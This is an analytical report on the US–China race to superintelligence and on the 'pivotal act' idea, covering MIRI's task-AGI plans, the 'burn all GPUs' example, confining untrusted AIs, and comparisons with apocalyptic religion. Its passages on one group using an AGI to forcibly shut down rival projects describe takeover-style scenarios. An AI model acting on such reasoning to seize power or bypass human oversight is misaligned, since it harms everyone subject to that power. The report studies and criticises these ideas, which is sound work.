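Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research is meant to find out when a system has become dangerous, which doesn't help a developer that feels unable to stop. And if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems.

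Rendall and colleagues describe three kinds of danger: the United States could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. They are fairly cautious in their claims about war, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither the United States nor China would lightly attack a country with nuclear weapons. But AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. A large share of the world's advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway.

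*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. If superintelligence would give one country power over all the others, the others have good reason to attack before it is ready, and whoever controls it could become a dictator at home. The paper distinguishes this race from the more common American goal of staying ahead in technology generally, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

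### Spending a lead on safety

The best reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that a leader can "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment. The race model partly supports this. At an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also fairly present a technical argument for staying at the frontier, though they reject its conclusion. Results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, so safety researchers need strong ones to study. Strong systems can also do some of the safety research themselves. A country that stopped early would therefore have more time for safety research but worse tools for doing it.

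In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what goes on inside them, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. If that is right, it matters a good deal who wins the race. His company, Anthropic, argues in two scenarios for 2028 that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. If so, they can stay ahead without going as fast as possible.

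Safety rules may not reduce America's lead over China much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that their effect on the race is too small to tell whether they help or hurt. If so, a government that drops them to beat China is giving up safety for almost no advantage in the race.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would use its lead as promised. They find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned. Companies have a mixed record. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never delivered the computing power. But Amodei and some of his competitors committed to safety measures in 2026, while they were ahead.

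The leader may also lose its lead before it can use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where five means a company can keep out a determined foreign government. A rival that steals the trained model gets most of the benefit without doing the research. Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, writing for Lawfare in 2026, add that competitors copy AI so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up.

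Amodei's version of the lead argument avoids some of these objections, because he wants to slow American companies down while keeping China further behind. Stan reports that Amodei asked Washington to crack down on chip sales, chip smuggling and Chinese use of datacenters abroad. In the race model, this increases the lead, D, without anyone having to hurry. It may also increase the enmity, e, and Beijing did respond by comparing his plan to a Cold War script. The plan makes the world safer if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity, but nobody has measured either.

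### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has made the most sustained case that China isn't racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods probably wouldn't reach it. The leadership mainly wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports. The government was also taking steps on safety, including support for a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

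China's official plans and its AI funding both fit this account. The plans barely mention AGI, and China's economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, inventions that changed the world but that nobody won in a single race. Transformer reports that Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

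Much of this evidence comes from one small group of researchers. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite him for the same point, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, reaches a milder version of the conclusion in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that the competition is real but questions Washington's picture of a single race for AGI with a permanent prize.

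Some evidence points the other way. Amadori and colleagues cite a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. Chinese companies are also close enough to the frontier that their government could change course. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A small gap on tests would make a late start easier, though it doesn't show that anyone is trying to build superintelligence.

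In the autumn of 2026, Rendall and colleagues still concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They also noted that Washington was letting Nvidia sell China some of its powerful H200 chips, which would be odd in an all-out race. Their evidence is public, so it can't rule out a secret project, though a project on the scale that Aschenbrenner describes would use enough electricity to be hard to hide. As of late 2026, the case that Beijing is in an all-out race remains weak, but the case that it could join one is much stronger, especially since the recent acceleration in AI has given every government a new reason to reconsider.

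### The German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have raced hard against rivals whose efforts they overestimated. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission and Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one, began in earnest that same year.

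In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were in building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterward because his reason for joining no longer applied. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the first test came ten weeks after Germany surrendered. In the race model, learning that the rival is far behind lets the leader slow down and take more care. The news from Strasbourg hardly affected the project's pace, because by then the bomb had other uses.

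The Americans' secrecy had also helped to alert a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov. In 1942 he noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission, inferred that the Allies were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

The Manhattan Project is also an unusually clear example of enmity below 1. In 1942 some of its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, later recalled thinking that, even during the war with Germany, it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. The work continued because calculations indicated that the fire could not spread.

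The "missile gap" came next. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American officials predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was even lower, and the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

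The United States deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles anyway. The Soviet Union tried to reduce the American lead by putting missiles in Cuba, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how much the Soviet buildup was a response to the American one, but the two countries were certainly racing by then.

The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had produced some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength. Rendall and colleagues see a parallel in the AI industry, which also has private information and stands to gain from foreign threats. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a project's leaders could take catastrophic risks if they wrongly believe the race is close. It adds that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before, and recommends spending heavily on intelligence, such as monitoring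 datacenters' electricity use and tracking smuggled chips.

Both of these cases are famous partly because the fear was mistaken. Governments also underestimate their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but American analysts had thought 1953 the most likely date. This history is a good reason to check what a rival is doing, but it doesn't show what China is doing now.

### Race language and regulation

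American technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation before most people had heard of AGI. In 2018, according to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than thirty times, in some cases to argue for looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said it was an open secret in Washington that mentioning China can get almost anything approved.

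People use this argument, but it is harder to show that it works. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

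The federal record is mixed as well. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. David Sacks defended the decision, saying the order had "hamstrung" American companies with no regard for whether China would restrict its own. He cited a Chinese model released on the day of the revocation, but Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke the order, so the model can't have been the original reason. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned of losing to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

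Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. This belief makes sense only if the lead would last, the rules slow companies down substantially, and the extra speed would help national security more than the lost oversight would harm it. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, and is most persuasive about the first. A lead that disappears in months doesn't justify giving up rules that may take years to restore. The claim that good rules often speed up innovation rests largely on studies of environmental regulation, which may not apply to AI.

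The argument was still in use in September 2026, when Trump answered Amodei's call for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two weeks later, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. So race language did not prevent every safety measure. But the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, and Gan's model predicts that it will not slow them down.

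The language may weaken regulation in China too. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant told the group that the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

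## What is a pivotal act, and what is the argument for one?

The White House accord covers only the companies that signed it, so a company that learned to build superintelligence later could ignore it. A pivotal act is an action big enough to deal with those later companies too. The standard account of the term is *Pivotal act*, a page on Arbital, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment. It defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

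The billion-year timescale is meant to exclude most good deeds. A cure for cancer would save millions of lives a year, but it would make no lasting difference if an unaligned superintelligence later killed everyone. The same page also gives a more practical definition of a pivotal act as an event that secures a win for humanity or drastically raises the chance of one.

Neither definition requires violence, secrecy, a single company acting alone, or even AI. One of Arbital's candidates is to enhance human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), one participant counts an international ban on AI as a pivotal act, and complains that people often take the term to mean taking over the world. The more alarming idea that one laboratory would use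 AGI to stop all the others comes from an argument about who will be able to act in time.

### A guarded term

Until November 2021, "pivotal" covered any event that settled the future, good or bad. Arbital's list of pivotal events included an unaligned AI taking over the universe as well as ways to prevent that. Researchers found this awkward because someone who asked for the easiest pivotal act wanted a way to save the world, and destroying it is probably much easier. On Arbital, "pivotal act" now means only the good events, and the bad ones are called "existential catastrophes". Older discussions may use "pivotal" for both.

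The term was becoming popular at about the same time. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), Raymond Arnold recalls that the page went up in 2015 but he only began hearing the term in 2020. It spread quickly after Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a series of conversations about AI risk in 2021. Arnold thinks most people picked up the term from context and never read the page.

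They therefore missed the warning near the top that this is a "guarded" term, meaning its definition is deliberately narrow because people will be tempted to stretch it. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety. A researcher knows she can finish a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment, but she may get nowhere on how to make something smarter than herself safe. She could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to have an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but truck drivers' jobs are one of many influences on economic growth, and growth is one of many influences on war. Arbital calls this kind of argument a bait and switch because it uses the danger of extinction to attract money for ordinary research.

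One of Arbital's examples shows how strict the definition is. An untrusted AI is so confined that it can only produce proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A computer checks each proof and then deletes it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This would advance mathematics, which helps alignment research, but nobody has named a theorem whose proof would make the world safe, so Arbital doesn't count the AI as pivotal. The AI would count if somebody thought of a clever enough use for it.

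The other example does count. An AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies on computers at 10,000 times normal speed, so each copy has about 190 years to think in one week. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would not exist without the AI, and they could check their work without hurrying while little time passed for everyone else. According to Arbital, that could determine whether the future has nearly all of its possible value or almost none.

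Preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, even if only for a time, also counts as a pivotal act. Making a billion dollars on the stock market doesn't, and neither does an expensive treatment that adds five points to some people's IQ. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, doesn't count either, because a proof doesn't solve the alignment problem.

The bar for catastrophes is equally high. If robotic cars in many cities malfunctioned at once and ran people over, Arbital would not call it an existential catastrophe, because humanity would recover. The borderline cases on the good side are a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to an IQ of at least 120. Arbital presumably treats the world government as borderline because it might hold the danger off for a long time,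 but somebody would still have to solve alignment.

### The deck of cards

Arbital also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and most other cards are lesser inventions such as chess programs and voice assistants. Someone keeps dealing until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game.

Suppose the deck has one red ace and nine black ones. The first ace dealt has a 10 percent chance of being red, no matter how many ordinary cards are in the deck or how slowly the dealer deals. So a card that slows the deal by 1 percent doesn't count as pivotal. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 percent to 90 percent would count, even though the game would continue. The fifty fast researchers are an example. A joker that prevented any ace from ever appearing would certainly matter in a billion years, but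 it might not be good, because humanity would never get a red ace.

A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal". With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point is worth 80 million lives on average, so an act can fall well short of pivotal and still be among the best things anyone has ever done. Arbital doesn't specify how large a gain, between one point and eighty, would make an act pivotal. Some readers dislike any such threshold because they think small improvements can add up.

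The comparison also assumes that the dealer's speed doesn't affect the color of the aces, but alignment researchers could use extra time to turn black aces red. Arnold complains that people use "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reply is that a delay can qualify, but only if somebody has a plan for using it. For example, if a plan were certain to work if humanity survived for six years after the first AGI, an act that secured those six years would be enough.

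### From Friendly AI to one limited task

Yudkowsky had made most of the argument for a pivotal act years earlier, using the card analogy. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the chapter with the line about atoms, he imagined developers who built only AIs that chose to stay below a fixed level of ability. He argued that these AIs would make no difference unless they could defeat more powerful ones or keep anyone from building them, because other people would keep dealing cards until an ace came up.

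His solution then was to make sure the first sufficiently intelligent AI was built right. He classified strategies by how many people had to cooperate. Giving up a technology tends to require everybody, which he considered impossible. Passing laws requires a majority and usually takes decades. A local strategy requires only one group with enough money and skill. It could work if the first AI to cross some threshold of intelligence would decide what happened to everyone else. In that case, one team would have to get one AI right before anyone else built one to a lower standard.

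Yudkowsky had been working toward that AI for years. MIRI was founded in 2000, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features a superhuman AI would need to be benevolent, or "Friendly". Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wrote in its *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a group much like it, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less confident that MIRI should try. When the two revised the bylaws that year, they compromised on wording that allowed MIRI to build a smarter-than-human AI "as necessary".

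They had reason to think a careful team would start at a disadvantage. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one of Yudkowsky's colleagues guessed that the fastest route to AGI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, and that someone thinking about safety from the beginning would build something very different. Dai, who had argued against the Friendly AI plan since 2004, still thinks it would have been a bad plan even if alignment had turned out to be easy, partly because a small team could never have checked its own work well enough.

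The plan became less ambitious around 2015 or 2016. The old goal was what Nick Bostrom called a sovereign, an AI that would act on its own judgment about the long-term future. The new goal was a "task AGI", which would follow a series of limited orders from people. If asked to paint one car pink, it should paint that car without turning the rest of the universe into pink cars.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why this might be easier. A task AGI can stop and ask what its users meant. Its developers can limit its power to what the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could. They also have to explain only the job to it, not everything that people value. Even so, the page estimates that the change might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

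One disadvantage of a task AGI is that it obeys its users, so they face temptation every time they use it. An AGI capable of a pivotal act could also do much else that its owners might want. With a sovereign, people face temptation mainly while they are building it, before anyone has special power.

A limited AGI might also be too slow to matter. In a discussion on the same page, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that an AI that had to consult people about every important decision would be "operating at an incredible disadvantage". He preferred an AI that predicted what people would tell it to do. Yudkowsky thought it would be much harder to make such predictions reliable than to build a cautious machine that does one job. According to a participant in the discussion under Dai's essay, people at MIRI also expected AI to advance in a jump so large that whoever made it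 could get by with an inefficient system. The plan for a limited AGI therefore assumed a big lead, much like Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a lead on safety.

A fundraising appeal by MIRI (2017) put the pieces together. It started from a good long-term future and worked backward, asking at each step what was most likely to have led there:

- Humanity would need a stable period in which to work out what a good future is, because anyone who chose in a hurry would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
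- A stable period would require an end to the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody could cause an existential catastrophe with AGI at almost any time.
- Ending that period would probably take a new technology, and the likeliest way to get one soon enough was to have a task AGI do a small number of science and engineering jobs.
- The AGI should have only the abilities needed for those jobs, since every additional ability would make alignment harder.
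- A trustworthy and secure project would have to build it, with a detailed understanding of how it worked and enough of a lead to spend a lot of time on safety.

MIRI did not believe that any existing project met the last condition. It was describing the most plausible way for things to go well, not announcing that it would build the AGI itself. People who were around MIRI at the time still disagree about how much Yudkowsky wanted MIRI to build it. MIRI later expected to put policy and communications ahead of research, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024).

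In MIRI's scheme, a pivotal act gives people time to think about a good future rather than creating one. The people who perform it are supposed to end the danger and decide as little else as possible, though this depends on their wanting to stop there.

### Why not something weak and safe?

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. By then he doubted that anybody would manage a pivotal act, but he still thought survival depended on one. The list made "burn all GPUs" the stock example. He considered every act he knew of that might work too politically unacceptable to discuss, so he chose one that required slightly more power than necessary and that he could honestly say he did not advocate. He would not have given an AGI that job, because having to find every chip in a complicated world would make the AGI needlessly hard to align.

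Yudkowsky uses the example to test alignment proposals. When a researcher suggests a way to keep an AI safe, he asks how it would apply to an AI that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks most clever proposals fail this test, either because the safe AI couldn't do anything so powerful or because an AI that could do it wouldn't be safe. Dai points out that burning all the GPUs wouldn't solve the problem, since everyone would start making new ones the next day. Dai recalls that Yudkowsky had a different task in mind, which he kept secret, and suspects it had similar flaws.

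Many people hoped that a fairly weak AI could perform an act strong enough to prevent catastrophe. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal weak act" and argues that none exists. If people could already stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, they wouldn't need to wait for AGI. They can't, because the others are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped, so an AI would have to contribute something that people couldn't have worked out themselves. But an AI that can do that can also surprise its owners, who can't foresee everything its plan will do. Such an AI isn't "passively safe" (too weak to do serious harm).

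His example of an inadequate act is using GPT-4, then an unreleased language model, to improve public debate by posting well-informed arguments on Twitter. He thought this would be "cool" but would not keep Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Even if somebody stopped Facebook, an open-source group might destroy the world a year after that.

The argument is strong against plans like the Twitter one, but it doesn't rule out everything in between. People can often check an answer they couldn't have found, and proofs are the clearest case. Yudkowsky replies that no answer of this kind would save the world. That may be true, but his evidence is mainly that people have looked for one and failed. He also assumes that other developers will keep refusing to stop. A modest AI that made a treaty much easier to verify might change their minds without overpowering anybody,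 and the developers' capabilities alone don't rule that out.

### The argument in steps

Combining MIRI's scheme of 2017 with Yudkowsky's list of 2022 gives an argument with seven premises:

1. Sooner or later, somebody will be able to build AI powerful enough to kill everyone.
2. Nobody yet knows how to align such an AI, and the first serious failure would leave no chance to try again.
3. As chips spread and algorithms improve, more and more groups will be able to build it, including careless ones.
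4. Laws, treaties and voluntary restraint will not stop all of these groups for as long as necessary.
5. The first group with an AGI it can control will, for a limited time, be able to stop them.
6. No much weaker act would stop them.
7. Aligning an AGI well enough for one limited task is easier than aligning one to run the whole future.

The conclusion is that a careful group should try to build the first AGI, give it just enough ability for a pivotal act, use it for that, and leave everything else for later.

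Someone can accept that the danger is real and still reject the conclusion. A person who thinks governments could stop dangerous AI by treaty rejects premise 4 and sees no need for a laboratory to act on its own. Premise 5 requires one group to get far ahead of the rest, so it is open to the same doubts as the race argument's claim about a decisive strategic advantage.

Premise 2 also counts against the plan. The ignorance that makes a rival's AGI dangerous makes one's own dangerous too, and the plan requires somebody to run an extremely powerful AI before anybody has had much practice. Yudkowsky knows this and has set a low standard for success. In the 2022 list, he would accept an AGI that completed a pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That gamble would be monstrous in any ordinary situation, but he would take it because he thinks everybody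 will die otherwise.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 5 percent a year, and the danger will last fifty years unless somebody ends it. If nobody does, humanity's chance of surviving all fifty years is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 7.7 percent. These numbers, like those below, are illustrative.

Now suppose that a group could attempt a pivotal act today. The attempt has a 30 percent chance of ending the danger for good, and otherwise causes the catastrophe. Thirty percent is a terrible chance, but it is nearly four times as good as 7.7. At a lower yearly risk, the attempt looks much worse:

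| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 50 years without the attempt | Is the attempt better? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | No, it halves the chance of survival |
| 2.4% | 30% | The two are about equal |
| 5% | 7.7% | Yes |

Two people who agree on how likely a pivotal act is to work could still disagree about whether to attempt it, if one thinks the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 percent and the other thinks it is 5 percent. Nobody can measure this risk directly, because the catastrophe hasn't happened.

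How long the danger lasts also matters. At a risk of 5 percent a year, the chance of survival falls below 30 percent after about 24 years. At 1 percent, this takes about 120 years. If the risk never fell, even a small yearly risk would make a 30 percent chance look good to someone who cared about a distant enough future.

Yudkowsky expects the risk to rise much faster than this. He wrote in 2022 that two years after one group could destroy the world, five others would be able to. If each of these six groups had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the combined risk would be 47 percent a year, and humanity would have a 28 percent chance of surviving two years. Someone who believed this would have very little time to look for alternatives.

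But even a group in this position might do better to wait. At a yearly risk of 5 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile if the extra safety work would raise the attempt's chance of success from 30 percent to more than about 31.6 percent. At a yearly risk of 47 percent, the chance would have to rise to about 56 percent. A group that overestimates the danger from its rivals will therefore act too soon, with an AI it understands less well than it could have.

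The calculation changes most if people can reduce the risk in other ways. Suppose the risk starts at 5 percent a year but halves every ten years, because governments inspect datacenters, companies accept limits and researchers get better at alignment. Humanity's chance of surviving fifty years is then about 37 percent, which is better than its chance with the attempt. If the risk keeps halving, the chance of surviving indefinitely is still about 36 percent. So a high risk today can justify the attempt only if premise 4 also holds, that nothing else will bring the risk down fast enough.

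## Is a pivotal act like the last battle?

A pivotal act is most like the last battle in that the losing side can do very little. In Revelation 20, fire from heaven destroys the nations before they can attack the holy city. In the best-known versions of a pivotal act, a group with a controllable AGI shuts down every other AI project, and those projects could probably do just as little to stop it. Yudkowsky has compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI to everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. He meant an AI that nobody controls, but an obedient one would presumably give its owners a similar advantage. Arbital calls pivotal acts events that "upset the current gameboard", which suggests that the group wouldn't have to outplay its rivals.

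The other features of the last battle fit a pivotal act less well. A pivotal act may better fit two other religious patterns, the catastrophe that believers can prevent and the "restrainer" who holds back the end. Published authors have described both patterns and applied parts of them to AI. The feature-by-feature comparison of a pivotal act with the last battle is this report's own.

### One stroke, without a promise

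Shutting down every rival project would be a single decisive encounter, partly because the group attempting it would get only one try. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could practice burning all the GPUs by failing a thousand times, because people would notice. Other pivotal acts have no decisive moment. Enhancing human intelligence, for example, could take decades, and it would be hard to say afterward when humanity had won.

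Nobody promises that a pivotal act will succeed. John describes the enemy's defeat in Revelation as if he had already seen it, and Rantisi, the Hamas leader, said that his side could not lose. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects to lose, and by 2022 he was advising colleagues to judge their work by how much it raised humanity's chance of survival, even if that chance stayed close to zero. His story also contains an overwhelming power, but people have to build it, and they don't yet know how to make it do what they want. They would also have to choose the task, decide when to begin and stop when it was done, whereas in Revelation God takes care of all this.

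The result of a pivotal act may not last, either. One act on Arbital's list is to prevent all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. Temporary prevention is the nice case because a permanent ban might also deprive humanity of everything a well-aligned superintelligence could do. In Revelation, an angel chains Satan for a thousand years before the final war, and an act that only delays hostile superintelligences is more like that chaining than like the fire that ends the war. But Christ reigns during those thousand years, whereas the people who had carried out the act would still have to solve alignment and work out what a good future is.

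A pivotal act also involves no judgment. After the fire in Revelation 20, God judges the dead by what they have done. If an AI destroyed a careless company's chips, the company's owners would lose a lot of money but still live in the same safer world as everyone else. Any deaths, even the billion that Yudkowsky would risk, would have nothing to do with guilt, whereas the killing in Revelation is aimed at the enemy.

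Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) contrasts older Christian movements, which expected Christ to transform society into a permanent utopia, with the modern fear of a "techno-apocalypse", in which technology destroys society. The pivotal act falls between the two, because it uses technology to prevent the destruction and leaves the utopia for later.

How close the likeness is depends on the plan:

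| Feature | A benevolent AI runs the future | An AI shuts down rival projects | An AI runs fast copies of fifty researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides divided by good and evil | No, careful and careless builders | No, careful and careless builders | No |
| No settlement possible | Advocates doubt that everyone would agree to stop | Advocates doubt that everyone would agree to stop | The plan needs no one else's agreement |
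| One decisive encounter | Yes, when the AI takes charge | Yes | No, the researchers still have to succeed |
| Lasting result | Yes | Only if people use the time well | Only if the researchers succeed |
| Victory assured by a higher power | No | No | No |
| Ordinary rules suspended | Probably, since the AI would answer to nobody | Yes | Not toward rivals |

The benevolent AI was Yudkowsky's original plan, and it is the closest of the three to a religious story. A superhuman agent would end the danger and then bring about a good future for everyone, which is most of what Wessinger means by millennialism. But Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI gave up this plan for a task AGI, which they thought would be easier to align. If they had been attached to the original plan mainly because it resembled a story of salvation, they would probably have been slower to abandon it. This is only modest evidence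 against that motive, since the task AGI still has to save the world.

### Breaking the rules in an emergency

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch describes people who argue, sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously, that a team with safe AGI should shut down all other AGI projects "forcibly (even if nonviolently)". Companies and governments in dozens of countries own the chips, and destroying those chips would be a crime in nearly all of these countries, even if nobody were hurt. A government that lost its datacenters this way might well call it an act of war.

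People who believe they are fighting a cosmic war also give themselves permission to break rules. Many of the radical Muslims whom David Cook studied thought that being victims justified anything they did. On this view, an action is right because of who performs it, so there is no point in asking whether something less harmful would have worked. Advocates of a pivotal act, by contrast, have to show that the danger is real, that the act would stop it and that nothing gentler would, and critics can challenge each claim.

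The advocates can also answer that secular law and ethics already allow for emergencies. During a fire in San Francisco in December 1849, John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, ordered a house blown up to stop the flames from spreading. The owner sued because he had been carrying out his goods and could have saved more. In 1853 the California Supreme Court ruled for Geary, holding that someone who destroys a house in good faith and from apparent necessity, to save the buildings around it, doesn't have to pay for it. Someone who thinks AI is about to kill everyone can say that burning the GPUs is the same kind of act on a larger scale.

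The argument is reasonable, but everyone in San Francisco could see the fire, whereas a laboratory planning a pivotal act in secret would decide for itself whether there was an emergency, and its rivals would have no chance to show that it was wrong. Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that Britain could justify bombing German cities while it stood nearly alone against a Nazi victory, but not once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, which is when Britain dropped most of its bombs on Germany.

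Yudkowsky's public proposal gives the emergency powers to governments. In a March 2023 article in *TIME*, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. Readers argued about how to describe this in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. One stressed that the article asked for a clear policy, not for any particular strike now. Another thought the policy made sense, but warned that needing "international treaties with teeth" did not make it "open season" for other ideas that sound similarly extreme.

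A strike to enforce a published rule is easier to defend than a secret act by a company, because the target has had a warning and can avoid the strike by complying. But Yudkowsky would also apply the rule to countries that never signed the treaty, so his proposal would still violate some borders without consent. Whether that is justified depends on how likely the datacenter is to cause a catastrophe and how likely the strike is to start a nuclear war.

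### Catastrophes that believers can prevent

Wojcik (2011), in *Avertive Apocalypticism*, contrasts the belief that people can avert the end with the more common view that nobody can. Many evangelical Christians expect a fixed sequence of disasters before Christ returns, and some of them regard efforts to bring peace to the Middle East as heresy, because peace would contradict God's plan. In avertive apocalypticism, disaster usually depends on whether people pray, repent or perform the right ritual. Wojcik calls it "avertive millennialism" when believers also expect their efforts to bring about collective salvation.

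Most of his examples are harmless. Veronica Lueken, a Catholic visionary in Queens, New York, reported messages from the Virgin Mary for more than twenty years. According to the messages, a comet, a third world war and other disasters would kill three-quarters of humanity unless people did penance and prayed the rosary. The Aetherius Society, a UFO religion based in Los Angeles, stores the power of prayer in "Spiritual Energy Batteries" and releases it when disaster threatens. Its members take credit for ending the Cold War and preventing an earthquake that would have put California under the Pacific.

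The nearest thing to a pivotal act in Wojcik's chapter is the Harmonic Convergence of August 16–17, 1987. The author José Argüelles taught that the world had reached a turning point between destruction and salvation. He said that at least 144,000 people had to gather at sacred places then, or humanity would enter a cycle of destruction. Tens of thousands took part at Stonehenge, Machu Picchu and elsewhere, and the organizers said it had worked. Like a pivotal act, this was supposed to be one deliberate action at a critical time, large enough to change everyone's future, but it relied on volunteers meditating and didn't require them to overpower anyone.

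Other groups give the warning without much hope. The Ashtar Command, supposedly a fleet of thousands of spaceships, told its earthly contacts that people could still avert catastrophe by laying down their arms but showed no sign of doing so. Yudkowsky's warnings have a similar tone, but he offers no refuge, whereas the Ashtar Command promised to evacuate a chosen few.

Wojcik also found that groups can explain a failed prophecy by saying they prevented the disaster. In the late 1980s, members of the Church Universal and Triumphant built fallout shelters in Montana. Their leader, Elizabeth Clare Prophet, gave March 15, 1990, as one possible date for a nuclear attack. When no attack came, about half of the three to four thousand people who had moved to Montana left. Prophet later told her church that its prayers and preparations had prevented the war.

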